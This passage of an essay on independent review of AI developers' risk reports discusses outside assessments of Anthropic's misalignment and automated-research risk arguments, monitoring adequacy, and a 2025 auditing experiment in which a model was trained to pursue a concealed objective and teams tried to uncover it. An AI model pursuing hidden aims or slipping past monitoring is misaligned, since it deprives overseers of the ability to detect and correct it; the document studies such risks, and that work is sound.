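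Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

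These findings are compatible because they concern different arguments. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted an argument from inability, that the models are not capable enough to cause serious harm, but were unconvinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, so this one may not hold for long.

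The review is also limited as an independent check, because someone who reads only a company's report can find gaps in the argument but can't tell whether the company has described its tests accurately or left out those that went badly. Under the UN rules for driverless cars, an approval authority can at least carry out spot checks.

METR later had much better access to Anthropic's evidence on another subject, the risk from models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed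 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different subjects, comparing them can't show how much the extra access mattered.

In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. Four teams are a very small sample, but the result suggests that readers of a review should check early what access the reviewers had.

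Outside review can also improve a company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Readers can compare the versions to see what the criticism changed.

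A right of veto puts this at risk, even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and can't know whether it blocked others. One simple remedy would be for the company and the reviewer to announce each review, its scope and its due date before the work begins. Anyone could then notice if a review failed to appear.
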